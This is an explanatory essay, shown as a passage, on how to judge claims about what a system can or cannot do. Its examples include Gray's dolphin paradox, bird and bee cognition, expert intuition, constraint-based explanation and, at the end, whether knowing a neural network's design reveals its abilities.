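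The dolphin had overtaken the ship, so Gray knew it could swim that fast. He accepted the usual figure for muscle power and decided that the drag must be lower than he had calculated. He thought the beating tail might draw water along the body and keep the boundary layer laminar. The puzzle became known as *Gray's paradox*.

Many researchers looked for the dolphin's method of reducing drag. In 1960 Max Kramer reported that a torpedo with an artificial skin modelled on a dolphin's had 59% less drag than one with a fully turbulent flow. Navies were interested, but attempts to replicate the result with a similar skin failed.

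Gray's main mistake was his figure for muscle power. *A Porpoise for Power* (2005), by the biologist Frank Fish, explains that Gray took it from human oarsmen who had rowed for three to five minutes, whereas the dolphin had swum past the ship in seven seconds. Muscles can produce far more power in a short burst, when they don't have to wait for the blood to bring oxygen. Fish's *The myth and reality of Gray's paradox* (2006) puts the power Gray's dolphin needed, with a turbulent boundary layer, at 122 watts per kilogram of muscle, only slightly more than the estimated 110 it could produce in a sprint.

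Gray's other inputs were doubtful too. The dolphin may have been riding the waves around the ship, which would have made it faster for the same effort. Because the power needed rises with the cube of speed, a dolphin that could reach only 90% of the observed speed by itself would need about 27% less power. Gray's figures also imply that about 18% of the dolphin's weight was swimming muscle, or 16 kg out of 91 kg. Later dissections put the share at about 26%, in which case each kilogram of muscle would have to produce only about 83 watts.

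Gray also made a mistake in the opposite direction by treating the dolphin as a rigid body. A swimming dolphin bends its body and beats its tail, which may require three to five times as much power. Correcting this mistake alone would bring the paradox back, so better guesses about the inputs could not settle the question, and somebody had to measure what a dolphin can do.

In 2014 Fish and three colleagues published such a measurement. They trained two bottlenose dolphins to swim along a thin curtain of tiny air bubbles rising from a porous hose at the bottom of a pool. A high-speed camera tracked the bubbles as each tail stroke left a vortex in the water. The researchers calculated the forward force from the strength of the vortex, the width of the tail and the speed of the stroke. The force reached about 700 newtons in steady swimming and 1,468 newtons when a dolphin accelerated from rest.

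During these starts, each kilogram of swimming muscle produced as much as 100 watts, while Gray's comparison with other mammals had allowed only about 17 (122 divided by 7). The drag coefficients also matched those of a turbulent boundary layer, so the dolphins had no special means of avoiding drag and didn't need one. In a later check, Fish, Williams and colleagues applied the bubble method to a dolphin holding itself upright with much of its body out of the water (*Experimental Measurement of Dolphin Thrust Generated during a Tail Stand Using DPIV*, 2018). The measured force roughly equalled the weight the tail had to support.

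The dolphins in the pool swam no faster than 3.7 m/s, so this experiment didn't reproduce Gray's sprint. An estimate from the 1960s put the power of a spotted dolphin accelerating to 11.1 m/s at about 86 watts per kilogram of body mass, four times what Gray had calculated for his dolphin. The spotted dolphin could keep this up for only 1.5 seconds.

The paper *Gray's paradox* (2014) raises a more basic objection, that comparing drag power with muscle power is a mistake. A swimmer that bends from side to side uses most of its muscle energy to move its body sideways, and the resulting thrust balances the drag. On this view, a calculated drag power greater than the muscle power need not be a contradiction. This objection is to the requirement premise and Fish's is to the bound, so the paradox fails if either is right.

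The *Tyrannosaurus* argument also used muscle figures, but they were safer because the maximum force per unit of cross-section varies little among vertebrates, so a value from living animals can be applied to extinct ones. Gray used muscle power, which varies greatly with how long the effort lasts. His figure came from some rowers working for several minutes, but he treated it as the maximum for mammalian muscle.

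### Birds without a neocortex

For much of the twentieth century, many scientists believed that the structure of a bird's brain ruled out complex thought. In mammals, the *neocortex* is a sheet of tissue, usually with six layers of cells, that forms most of the outer brain. It is involved in perception, memory, planning and, in people, language, and damage to it can take these abilities away. Birds have no such sheet, and the cells in most of the front part of their brains form clusters.

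Around 1900 the German anatomist Ludwig Edinger concluded that this part of a bird's brain was almost entirely an enlarged *striatum*, a region that lies deep inside the mammalian brain. Scientists of the time associated the striatum with instinct. Anatomists gave the bird regions names like "neostriatum" and "hyperstriatum", which made the conclusion sound like a description. The argument had this form:

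1. **Membership premise:** birds are animals without a layered neocortex.
2. **Bound premise:** no animal without a layered neocortex can do more than follow instincts and learn simple habits.
3. **Requirement premise:** remembering particular events, planning and making tools require more than that.

The bound premise rested on experience with mammals, in which the neocortex does much of this work, but that experience doesn't rule out other ways of doing it. The premise also used the phrase "more than simple habits" instead of a quantity that anyone could measure in a brain, and nobody had derived that threshold from a theory of what clusters of nerve cells can compute.

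In 2005 Erich Jarvis and colleagues, an international group of neuroscientists, published revised names for parts of the bird brain, with evidence for them. In mammals, the striatum stains strongly for certain chemicals, including dopamine and an enzyme called acetylcholinesterase. In birds, only a small region at the base of the forebrain does so. The genes active in the embryo also show that most of the bird's forebrain develops from the *pallium*, the part of the embryonic brain that produces the neocortex in mammals. The group therefore renamed the "neostriatum" the "nidopallium". They argued that the old names had influenced which experiments people did and how they interpreted the results.

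Birds still have no six-layered neocortex, so the membership premise remains true under the new names. The new names don't show that birds can plan, but they remove one reason to accept the bound premise, which had seemed plausible partly because anatomists thought birds had almost nothing but striatum to think with.

Birds' small brains were another reason to doubt their intelligence. A raven's brain weighs about 14 g, and a macaque monkey's more than 80 g. In 2016 Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues counted the neurons in the brains of 28 bird species. They dissolved the tissue to free the cell nuclei, stained the nuclei of neurons and counted them in samples of the liquid. Parrots and songbirds had on average twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass. The raven had about 1.2 billion in its pallium and the blue-and-yellow macaw about 1.9 billion, compared with about 1.7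 billion in a macaque's cortex. Brain mass had been a poor guide to the number of neurons because birds' neurons are packed more tightly than primates'.

### What crows and jays can do

Behavioural experiments test the conclusion directly. In 1998 Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson let scrub jays, which belong to the crow family, hide two foods in trays of sand. The jays prefer wax worms to peanuts, but had learned that worms rot. When the worms had been buried for four hours, the jays searched mainly where they had hidden them. When the worms had been buried for 124 hours, the jays searched mainly for the peanuts. A comparison group that had never experienced rotten worms preferred the worms in both cases. The researchers removed the food before the tests so that smell couldn't guide the birds. The jays must have remembered what they had hidden, where, and how long ago.

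In 2007, Caroline Raby and colleagues tested whether scrub jays plan ahead. Each morning they shut eight jays in one of two rooms, alternating between them, and served breakfast in only one. The food was powdered, so the birds couldn't store it. Then one evening the researchers unexpectedly gave the jays whole pine nuts, which they could hide in either room. The jays hid about three times as many in the room without breakfast. They might simply have linked that room with hunger, so the researchers ran a second experiment, serving a different food for breakfast in each room. The jays tended to hide each food in the room where it was usually missing.

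Tool-making is harder to interpret. In 2002 Alex Weir and colleagues gave a New Caledonian crow named Betty a straight piece of wire and a small bucket of food at the bottom of a tube. She bent the wire into a hook and lifted out the bucket in nine of ten valid trials. This showed that she could make a hook, but she may have adapted a habit of her species instead of solving an unfamiliar problem through insight, as many people thought. In 2016 Christian Rutz and colleagues reported that wild-caught crows of the same species also bend plant stems when they make tools.

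Recordings from single neurons link such abilities to the part of the brain that anatomists had dismissed in their old names for it. In 2013 Lena Veit and Andreas Nieder trained crows to look at a picture and then choose either the same picture or a different one, depending on a signal that changed from trial to trial. Many neurons in a region of the nidopallium fired at different rates depending on which rule applied. Monkeys have neurons that respond this way in the prefrontal cortex, part of the neocortex. Two quite different structures can therefore support the same ability, which philosophers call multiple realisability.

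### What a bee's brain allows

A honeybee has no pallium, and its brain has only about a million neurons. In 2001 Martin Giurfa and colleagues trained bees to fly into a Y-shaped maze. Each bee saw blue or yellow at the entrance, then chose between a blue arm and a yellow arm. The arm that matched the entrance led to sugar water. After the bees had learned this, the researchers replaced the colours with vertical or horizontal black-and-white stripes. The bees chose the matching stripes about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so they had learned something about matching that wasn't tied to colour. Other bees learned to choose the arm that differed from the entrance.

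In 2018 Alex Cope and colleagues showed in a simulation how a small network could do this matching task. Neurons respond less strongly to something they have responded to recently, so the matching pattern produces a weaker signal than the other one. The network only has to learn to go towards the weaker signal or away from it. It doesn't need to recognise the patterns or store a concept of sameness, even though people might describe the task as grasping that concept. The simulation refutes the claim that the task needs a large brain, but it doesn't prove that bees use this method.

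### Why legs are easier to judge than brains

The argument about *Tyrannosaurus* used a formula that relates the structure of a leg to the force it can resist. Anyone who disagrees can dispute a term, such as posture or muscle fibre length, and calculate how much the answer changes. The formula holds for chickens, alligators and dinosaurs because lever mechanics and muscle strength are nearly the same in all three.

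No comparable formula predicts from a brain's layout which tasks it can perform. Neuron counts are probably relevant, and Olkowicz and colleagues suggest that they help explain why parrots and crows do so well, but the counts don't reliably rank animals by ability. In 2014 researchers estimated that a long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, roughly twice as many as a person. Even if more neurons always meant more ability, we would still need to know how many a particular task requires. The bee experiments suggest that people tend to overestimate this number because they imagine how they would do the task themselves.

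Some facts about nervous systems do let biologists infer what an animal can't do. The fastest nerve fibres in mammals carry signals at about 100 m/s, so a signal from the tail of a 25 m whale takes at least a quarter of a second to reach its brain. The whale can't feel a touch on its tail and make a decision about it within a tenth of a second, however intelligent it is. This inference works because the task has a time limit and biologists can calculate the signal's minimum travel time from its distance and speed. Planning and insight don't yet have measurable requirements like this.

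### When does a trained eye deserve trust?

Experts often judge an animal without any calculation. A vet may see at a glance that a horse is about to go lame, and an anatomist may look at a skeleton and feel sure that the animal was a good climber. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein examined when such intuitions are reliable. Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of intuition, while Klein had studied its successes, for example among fire commanders. To their surprise, they agreed on most points.

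They define skilled intuition as recognition. Something in the situation brings back a pattern from memory, and the pattern supplies the answer. This can work only under two conditions:

- **A regular environment.** The signs that the expert can observe must have a stable relation to what the expert is trying to judge.
- **An opportunity to learn.** The expert needs long practice, with quick and clear feedback on whether past judgements were right.

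Nurses in newborn intensive care meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, although at first they couldn't say how. Researchers who interviewed them about particular cases identified the signs they had relied on, including some not yet in the medical literature. Forecasts of distant political events fail the first condition because too many chance events affect the outcome, and experts predicted them no better than ordinary newspaper readers.

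Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues but didn't wash his hands, so he infected the patients himself and his predictions came true. They use the psychologist Robin Hogarth's term *wicked* for an environment where people learn the wrong lesson from feedback.

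Kahneman and Klein cite a list of reliable experts by the psychologist James Shanteau that includes livestock judges. Livestock are well suited to expert judgement because they stand still, their relevant features are visible and judges see a great many of them. Palaeontologists are also well placed to identify bones, because bones of one species resemble each other closely and a more complete skeleton may later confirm or correct the identification, as the opossum's pelvis confirmed Cuvier's.

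The same palaeontologist has had no feedback about how fast an extinct animal ran. Kahneman and Klein call this *fractionated expertise*, and think it is normal in most professions. An auditor, for instance, may be good at checking accounts and poor at detecting fraud. Success at one task can give an expert unwarranted confidence in another, and neither the expert nor an observer can easily tell where the skill ends. Feeling certain is a poor guide, because people feel sure when the evidence is consistent, even if there is little of it.

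Judgements about the intelligence of birds met neither condition. Neocortex size may have been a fairly regular guide among mammals, but the relation didn't extend to animals with a different kind of brain. Feedback was scarce because people who believed that birds lacked the necessary tissue had little reason to give them difficult tasks, and the lack of impressive results then seemed to confirm the belief. In that respect the environment was somewhat wicked, although the mistake didn't change the birds as it had changed the typhoid patients.

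When signs are weak but still informative, a simple formula is often more accurate than an expert. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology. Formulas were more accurate in 63 of them and experts in 8, with no real difference in the other 65. Formulas have the advantage of giving the same evidence the same weight every time. This is a reason to score skeletons on several measured features, as researchers have done for *Allosaurus* and its relatives, rather than rely on an overall impression of how athletic an animal looks.

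Anatomists can also get feedback that fossils don't provide by estimating the top speeds of living species from unlabelled skeletons and comparing the estimates with measured speeds. Hutchinson and Garcia tested their model this way on a small scale, with the chicken and the alligator. The test would be less informative about *Tyrannosaurus*, because the largest living animal that runs on two legs, the ostrich, weighs about a fortieth as much.

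## When can internal details be ignored?

The claims that an airliner can't fly at an altitude of 100 km and that birds can't plan both ignore most of what goes on inside the system, but only the first is true. A sound argument about a system's limits can ignore internal details that make no difference to the outcome once certain general facts are fixed, as well as details that affect the outcome but can't take it past a certain limit.

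### Gas pressure and the positions of molecules

A litre of air at room temperature contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules. A full description in classical physics needs three numbers for each molecule's position and three for its velocity, or about 1.5 × 10²³ numbers in all. Yet three numbers are enough to calculate the pressure, using the ideal gas law:

P = NkT/V

Here P is the pressure, N the number of molecules, T the temperature above absolute zero, V the volume and k a constant. The pressure comes from molecules hitting the walls, so it depends on their positions and velocities. But rearranging the molecules without changing N, T or V would almost certainly leave the pressure the same.

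This is another case of conditional irrelevance, which the philosopher Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory autonomy*, defines more exactly. Let E be an outcome, X a few general facts and Y a large number of details. The details are conditionally irrelevant to E, given X, if three things are true:

1. Some changes in X change E.
2. Some changes in Y change E.
3. While X stays fixed, no further change in Y changes E.

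Woodward gives the example of a pigeon that pecks at red targets. Changing a target from green to scarlet makes the pigeon peck, so shade matters. But once we know the target is red, it makes no difference whether it is scarlet or crimson.

The third condition isn't quite true of a gas. By chance, all the molecules could gather in the left half of the container, and the pressure on the right-hand wall would fall to zero. If each of the N molecules is equally likely to be in either half, the probability of this is (1/2)^N, which is so small that nobody will ever see it happen. Woodward therefore accepts weaker versions of the condition, in which the details matter only in rare cases or only outside a certain range of circumstances.

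Whether details can be ignored depends on which outcome is being predicted. A speck of smoke in the same litre of air jiggles because molecules hit it unevenly. The direction of its next jump depends on individual molecules, so knowing the air's temperature and volume doesn't help to predict it.

According to *Autonomy generalised*, some lower-level details may matter even when the general facts make others irrelevant. Woodward thinks this is probably true of psychology, since facts about nerve cells are likely to affect many psychological outcomes even when all the psychological facts are held fixed.

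A system may also have no small set of general facts that makes its details irrelevant. Woodward quotes the physicists Goldenfeld and Kadanoff, who point out that if everything were this sensitive to detail, modelling a bulldozer would require modelling its quarks. To find out whether a system has such facts, researchers can vary the details while holding the general facts fixed, or derive the outcome from a theory.

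A limit argument can work even when the internal details are not conditionally irrelevant. Suppose the litre of air is sealed and insulated. The speed of its fastest molecule depends on the details of every collision, so nobody could calculate it from the temperature and volume. But however the molecules collide, the fastest one can't have more kinetic energy than the total energy of the gas, so its speed has a limit.

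### Limits that every mechanism obeys

In 1775 the Paris Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer examine designs for perpetual-motion machines. Today an examiner can reject such a design without finding the faulty part, because a machine that gave out more energy than it took in would violate the conservation of energy. The philosopher Marc Lange calls such a law a *constraint*. It describes "the framework into which any possible causal interaction would have to fit" (Lange 2023, *Explanations by Constraint*). An explanation by constraint shows that something happens because every possible mechanism must obey the constraint.

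*Conservation Laws in Scientific Explanations* (Lange, 2011) compares two derivations of Archimedes' principle, that a fluid pushes a submerged object upwards with a force equal to the weight of the fluid the object displaces. One derivation describes the mechanism. Pressure increases with depth, so the fluid pushes harder on the bottom of the object than on the top. For an upright cylinder of height h in a fluid of density ρ, the pressure difference is ρgh, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. If each end has area A, the net upward force is ρghA. Since hA is the cylinder's volume, this is the weight of the displaced fluid.

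The other derivation uses only energy. Suppose a force F slowly lifts an object of mass M through a distance d. The object gains potential energy Mgd. Fluid flows down to fill the space it leaves, as if a parcel of fluid of the same size and shape, with mass m, had sunk by d and lost energy mgd. If there is no friction, the work done equals the net gain in energy:

Fd = Mgd − mgd, so F = Mg − mg.

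Without the fluid, lifting the object would take a force of Mg, so the fluid must supply the remaining mg. This derivation shows that any frictionless fluid must push this hard, whatever it is made of. It uses neither pressure nor molecules, so it doesn't show how the fluid pushes.

Lange argues that the derivation from energy explains the force only if energy conservation really is a constraint. It might instead be a coincidence, with gravity conserving energy for one reason, electric forces for another, and so on. Physicists often treat it as a constraint because they can derive it from a more general principle, roughly that the laws of nature are the same at all times. The distinction also matters for limit arguments, because we can expect an undiscovered force to conserve energy only if conservation is a constraint.

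Mathematical constraints are even stronger. *What Makes a Scientific Explanation Distinctively Mathematical?* (Lange, 2013) discusses the bridges of Königsberg, which the mathematician Leonhard Euler considered in 1735. The city had four areas of land joined by seven bridges, and people wondered whether anyone could cross each bridge exactly once in a single walk. A walker who passes through an area uses two bridges, one to enter and one to leave. So if an area has an odd number of bridges, the walk must start or end there. A walk has only one start and one end, but all four areas had an odd number of bridges (one had five and the others had three each). The walk was therefore impossible, regardless of the walker's fitness or what the bridges were made of.

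Lange's other example is a double pendulum, which is one pendulum hanging from the end of another. Two angles describe its position. Each angle returns to its starting value after a full turn, so the set of all positions has the shape of the surface of a ring doughnut. We can picture the pendulum's potential energy as the height of a landscape on this surface. The pendulum can stay at rest wherever the landscape is level, which means at a pit, a peak or a pass between peaks. A theorem about doughnuts says that

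pits − passes + peaks = 0.

There must be at least one pit and one peak, and therefore at least two passes, so there are at least four resting positions. This count assumes ordinary passes, where the ground falls away on two sides. The result holds whatever the weights are made of, even with springs added.

Biologists also reason from constraints. Green and Jones (2016) describe the method in *Constraint-Based Reasoning for Search and Explanation*. Researchers first pick out a class of systems that share some structure and function but differ in their mechanisms. They then show that a general principle limits how that structure and function can be related, and conclude that every system in the class obeys the limit.

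One such principle is Fick's law, which describes how gases diffuse from places where they are concentrated to places where they are not. It implies that diffusing a distance x takes roughly x²/2D, where D is about 2 × 10⁻⁹ m²/s for oxygen in water. Oxygen therefore takes about four minutes to diffuse one millimetre, but about seven hours to diffuse one centimetre. Without knowing anything about an active animal's enzymes, we can work out that it has to be thin, as flatworms are, if it relies on diffusion alone to get oxygen to its cells.

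### Different mechanisms for the same job

Multiple realisability means that different mechanisms can do the same job. Lungs, gills and skin can all take up oxygen, and pendulum clocks and quartz watches both tell the time. In the 1960s Hilary Putnam used the idea to argue that animals with very different nervous systems could all feel pain.

Multiple realisability, which requires only that some different mechanisms do the same job, often lets us ignore the parts. Someone catching a train needs to know only that the station clock is right, not how it works. Woodward points out that conditional irrelevance is a much stronger condition. It requires that no difference in mechanism affects the outcome once the general facts are fixed. A pendulum clock and a quartz watch may keep equally good time on a shelf, but the pendulum clock fails on a rolling ship, so knowing that both are accurate on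 land isn't enough to predict which will work at sea.

Multiple realisability also undermines arguments of the form "it lacks part X, so it cannot do Y". People who argue this way assume that the only mechanism they know is the only one possible. The largest family of salamanders, for example, has no lungs, and its members take in oxygen through their skin and the lining of their mouths. An anatomist who had studied only mammals might wrongly conclude that a land animal without lungs can't breathe. People made the same mistake when they argued that birds can't plan because they have no neocortex.

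We can sometimes repair such an argument by referring to the role the part plays instead of the part itself. Green and Jones give the example of the bacterium *E. coli*, which swims in straight runs interrupted by random tumbles. When researchers add a chemical that attracts it, the bacterium tumbles less often for a while. It then returns to exactly its usual rate even though the chemical is still there, which lets it respond to further changes. Biologists call this *perfect adaptation*.

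In 2000 Tau-Mu Yi, John Doyle and colleagues argued that any system that adapts perfectly over a wide range of conditions must use *integral feedback*. Such a system keeps a running total of the difference between its output and its target, and feeds that total back to correct the output. The total stops changing only when the difference is zero, so the system can settle only at its target. Yi and colleagues expected that if the detailed model of the bacterium's molecules was wrong, the correct one would probably contain integral feedback too.

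In 2009 Wenzhe Ma and colleagues searched for every simple network that could adapt in this way, and found a second design, in which the signal travels along two paths. One path raises the output and the other cancels the rise, so a system can adapt perfectly without a feedback loop. A later review argued that both designs are forms of integral control. If that is right, perfect adaptation requires integral control but not any particular arrangement of parts.

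### The mechanist objection

Many philosophers of science think that explaining an event means describing the mechanism that produced it. Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, quotes a slogan for this view, "explaining why by explaining how". Carl Craver is one of its best-known defenders. According to Green and Jones, he thinks abstract mathematical models show how something could work, and may describe and predict its behaviour, but don't explain it.

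Mechanists also have a practical worry that a model that leaves out the mechanism may work well until conditions change, then fail without warning. For example, the ideal gas law implies that halving the volume of a gas at a fixed temperature doubles its pressure, which is roughly true of carbon dioxide at low pressure. But when carbon dioxide is compressed at 20 °C, it begins to turn into a liquid at about 57 times normal air pressure, and the pressure then stops rising while the volume keeps shrinking. Nothing in the equation P = NkT/V suggests that this will happen. Someone who knew that molecules attract each other and take up space would at least have a reason to distrust the equation when the molecules are crowded together.

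A bound can hold without explaining anything. We can calculate the height of a flagpole from the length of its shadow and the angle of the sun, even though the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is that high. Even if energy conservation were a coincidence and explained nothing about floating objects, it would still give the right value for the upward force on them. To find out whether a system can do a task, we need true premises, but they don't have to be explanatory.

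This reply doesn't remove the practical worry, because a bound can also fail when conditions change. Whether it fails depends on where it comes from. When carbon dioxide turns into a liquid, it stops obeying the ideal gas law, but a bound derived from energy conservation still holds because liquids conserve energy too. A bound based only on measurements of gases at low pressure might not hold for the liquid.

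Studying mechanisms can also help establish a bound. Green and Jones, who defend explanations by constraint, accept that researchers often need to know a lot about causes before they can tell which details matter.

### Testing the three premises

Testing the membership premise means checking whether the system can leave the class through tools, additions or learning. Nobody can stay underwater for an hour on one breath, but a diver with a tank of air can stay down that long. An animal with a heart and blood vessels can be much thicker than a flatworm because its blood carries oxygen to its cells. If a system can learn, a limit on what it can do today may not apply next year. For example, a child who can't do long division may be able to do it six months later.

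Euler's proof that no walk could cross each of Königsberg's seven bridges exactly once is still correct, but it stopped applying to the city after bombing in the Second World War destroyed two of them. Only two areas were then left with an odd number of bridges, so a walk could cross each of the remaining five exactly once by starting in one of those areas and ending in the other.

A broader class makes the membership premise safer but usually makes the bound harder to establish. Newcomb's law of size, for example, was plausible for enlarged copies of one flying machine but not for every machine anyone could build. It is therefore important to check that the membership and bound premises refer to the same class.

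The bound premise depends on whether the bound is a law or only a record of past designs. In the 1820s the best steam engines turned less than a tenth of the heat they used into work. Modern gas-fired power stations can exceed 60%, so the earlier figure was not a limit on all heat engines.

In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot found a limit on how much work a heat engine can produce from heat, whatever its design. In modern terms, an engine that takes in heat at temperature T₁ and releases waste heat at a lower temperature T₂ can turn at most a fraction 1 − T₂/T₁ of the heat into work, with both temperatures measured from absolute zero. With steam at 100 °C and surroundings at 20 °C, the limit is 1 − 293/373, or about 21%. Modern power stations can do better because they use much hotter gas, which raises the limit.

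Carnot's reasoning covers engines that nobody has invented. If an engine beat the limit, part of its work could drive an ideal engine in reverse, which would return to the hot side all the heat the first engine had taken from it. The energy for the remaining work could only come from the heat of the surrounding air, so the pair could run on that heat forever, which the second law of thermodynamics rules out.

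The difference between a law and a record matters outside physics too. Lange discusses a 2012 study by the linguists Charles Kemp and Terry Regier of the words for relatives in hundreds of languages. A language with one word for all relatives would be easy to learn but uninformative, and one with a separate word for each relative would be the reverse. Nearly all the languages studied come close to the best possible balance. Kemp and Regier argue that clumsier systems are absent because languages are under pressure to be easy to learn and informative, so an unusual language could be an exception. But no language can do better than the best possible balance, however strong the pressure.

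A good way to test a bound is to ask whether it would still hold for a member of the class built in an entirely new way. Lange (2012), in *There sweep great general principles*, uses such questions to separate constraints from coincidences, and thinks it is up to science to answer them. Andersen (2018), in *A pragmatist challenge to constraint laws*, argues that the answer isn't simply an empirical matter. In practice, it helps to look at how people derived the bound. A bound derived from the features that define the class also covers members that don't exist yet, while one derived from a list of existing members may not.

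One can test the requirement premise by asking whether the argument covers every route to the task. Euler didn't have to try all 5,040 orders in which someone might cross seven bridges, because his proof applies to any walk. Ma and colleagues also searched systematically, but only among small networks. The weakest support for a requirement is that nobody has thought of another route. Bickerton, for example, didn't consider that a rocket could leave its burnt fuel behind.

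The requirement also depends on what counts as doing the task. In another of Lange's examples, a mother can't divide 23 strawberries equally among her three children without cutting any, because 23 isn't divisible by three. If she only wants each child to have the same amount, she can cut them. Likewise, Euler's proof assumes that the walker can't take a boat. Puzzles come with such rules, but many practical tasks don't, so a system may succeed by a method that the argument doesn't cover.

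### How doubt adds up

Suppose someone applies these tests and gives the membership premise a probability of 0.95, the bound premise 0.90 and the requirement premise 0.80. The chances of error add up to 0.35, so the conclusion's probability is only guaranteed to be at least 0.65, even though each premise looks fairly safe.

This figure is a lower bound because it assumes that the errors never overlap. Imagine 100 equally likely situations, with the membership premise false in 5, the bound premise false in 10 and the requirement premise false in 20. If no two premises are ever false together, at least one is false in 35 situations, and all three are true in the other 65. Any overlap leaves more situations in which all three are true:

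| How the errors are related | Probability that all three premises are true |
|---|---|
| They never overlap | 0.65 |
| They are independent | 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 ≈ 0.68 |
| They overlap as much as possible | 0.80 |

The conclusion can still be true when a premise is false, because the system may be unable to do the task for some other reason. If there is a 65% chance that all three premises are true, and a 50% chance that the conclusion is true when at least one is false, the conclusion's total probability is 0.65 + 0.5 × 0.35, or about 0.83.

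More evidence can raise the guarantee, especially evidence for the most doubtful premise. Raising confidence in the requirement premise from 0.80 to 0.95 would raise the guarantee from 0.65 to 0.80, whereas complete certainty about the membership premise would raise it only to 0.70.

A large safety margin protects two premises from estimation errors. Suppose our best estimates are that a class of systems can reach 10 units and that the task needs 100. If we set the bound b at 10, even a small underestimate of the systems makes the bound premise false. If we set b at 30, both estimates can be wrong by a factor of three and both premises will still be true. If the estimates were 10 and 11, no choice of b would allow for errors that large.

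A second argument for the same conclusion can help too. If each argument has a 0.65 chance of having only true premises, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one has only true premises is 1 − 0.35 × 0.35, or about 0.88. But arguments about the same system often share a premise. If they all rely on a membership premise with a probability of 0.95, the chance that at least one has only true premises can't exceed 0.95, however many arguments there are.

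## Does knowing how a neural network was built tell us what it can do?

People who agree on every detail of a language model's design still disagree about whether such models can plan or reason, and even about whether anyone understands them. Yet the engineers who build a model choose its parts, write the code that trains it and can read any number inside the finished model, whereas palaeontologists have only part of a *Tyrannosaurus*. If knowing a design is ever enough to tell what a system can do, it should be enough for language models.

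### What the builders know

An artificial neural network consists of many simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called *weights*, adds the results and applies a fixed function f:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights and b is one more adjustable number. The *architecture* is how the units are connected. Most current language models are *transformers*, which work on text split into *tokens* (words or parts of words). A transformer's attention layers move information between tokens, and other layers process the information at each token.

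Training starts from random weights. The model receives a piece of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it gave the token that actually came next a probability of p, its error is −ln p, which is zero when p = 1 and grows as p falls. A procedure called *gradient descent* then works out how the error depends on each weight and changes the weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error:

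new w = old w − r × (∂error/∂w),

where r is a small number that sets the size of the step. The training program repeats this over an enormous amount of text. Developers usually continue with examples of helpful conversation, which turn the model into a chatbot.

According to Gyges, in *Do we understand how neural networks work?*, our understanding roughly stops at the parts people wrote, which are the mathematics, the objective and the training code. Nobody wrote the weights, though anyone with the file can read them. Gemma 2 2B, a small model, has about 2.6 billion weights. Reading them at one per second would take 82 years, and the reader would still not know which ones make the model rhyme.

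### Why design knowledge might be enough

In *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026) reject the claim that nobody knows how these networks work. They argue that we know the networks' structure because people designed it, and that we also know what the networks are for and what mathematical function they are meant to approximate. The networks can behave in surprising ways, but so can every computational system, from pendulums to databases. Guest and colleagues think that "understanding" has no technical meaning in these claims, and that an air of mystery helps companies sell AI.

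A double pendulum is a good comparison for a neural network. Nobody can predict its swings for long, because tiny differences at the start soon become large. But if someone releases it from rest and leaves it alone, its potential energy can never exceed its starting value. We might hope to find similar limits for neural networks.

Some of a neural network's limits are easy to find from how it was built. If a model's training text ended in June and it has no access to later information, it can't report the score of a football match played in July, except by a lucky guess. We can know this without inspecting its weights, because the information never reached the model. If the model is connected to a search engine, it does have access to later information, and the limit no longer applies.

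Every unit does the same simple sum, so a defender of design knowledge could also argue that understanding one unit seems enough to understand a billion of them.

A more cautious position is to set no limits on what a model can do, but to keep its training objective in mind when describing it. Suppose a user types "The capital of Australia is" and the model continues with "Canberra". The model has estimated which token is likely to follow in text like its training data, and has not checked the answer against the world. This is a good reason not to treat a fluent answer as proof of knowledge.

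The training objective does not specify how the model estimates the most likely continuation of a text. The most likely continuation of "4,817 × 362 =" is the correct product, and a model that gets such products right for numbers it has never seen must have some way of multiplying.

### What the recipe leaves open

In Marr's terms, we know a network's top level (its objective) and bottom level (its units and weights), but usually not the algorithmic level between them. A developer who trains a network on chess games doesn't choose whether it stores positions, counts pieces or looks ahead. The games may not determine this either, since two methods can produce the same outputs for every position in the training data but different outputs for new ones.

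In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a tiny transformer they had trained to do addition that wraps around at 113, as the hours on a clock wrap around at 12, so 100 + 20 gives 7. Early in training, the network was almost perfect on the sums in its training data but did badly on all others, as if it had memorised the answers. Much later, it suddenly became almost perfect on new sums too.

The researchers then took the network apart and found that it turned numbers into angles. A number a becomes an angle of 2πka/113, where k is a whole number, so adding two numbers means adding two angles. The network did this with identities such as

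cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β.

A full turn brings an angle back to its starting point, so the wrapping takes care of itself.

The network had the same units, architecture, objective and data at both stages of training, but it could do new sums only at the later stage. These four factors therefore don't determine the ability, in the sense of Davies and Russell's determination rule. Adding the length of training as a fifth factor would distinguish the two stages, but nobody had predicted from it that the network would add by rotating angles.

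The argument from one unit to many fails for a different reason. A limit on a single unit may not apply to a network of units. Suppose a unit's only input is the temperature of a room, and f always rises as its input rises. As the room warms up, the unit's output can only rise or only fall, depending on the sign of the weight, so the unit can't respond only to temperatures between, say, 18 °C and 24 °C. Three units together can. One switches on above 18 °C, another switches on above 24 °C, and the third subtracts the second signal from the first.

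Phrases like "just autocomplete" and "just statistics" hide this gap. Gyges accepts that a language model is literally autocomplete, but calls "just statistics" correct and misleading, because knowing that rivers are just water says almost nothing about any particular river. The word "just" adds a bound that the description doesn't contain:

1. **Membership premise:** a language model is a program trained to predict the next token.
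2. **Bound premise:** such a program can do no more than repeat and rearrange text it has seen.
3. **Requirement premise:** solving a new problem takes more than that.

The membership premise is true of a model's main training, but the bound premise, a claim about how well such programs generalise, needs separate evidence. In 2022 Aitor Lewkowycz and colleagues trained PaLM, a Google language model, further on technical text, and it solved about half of a set of difficult mathematics problems. They searched the training data for the 100 problems on which it did best and found no trace of them. Changing the wording or the numbers didn't worsen its performance. These results are evidence against the model simply repeating memorised answers, though they don't show what procedure it used.

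### A rhyme chosen in advance

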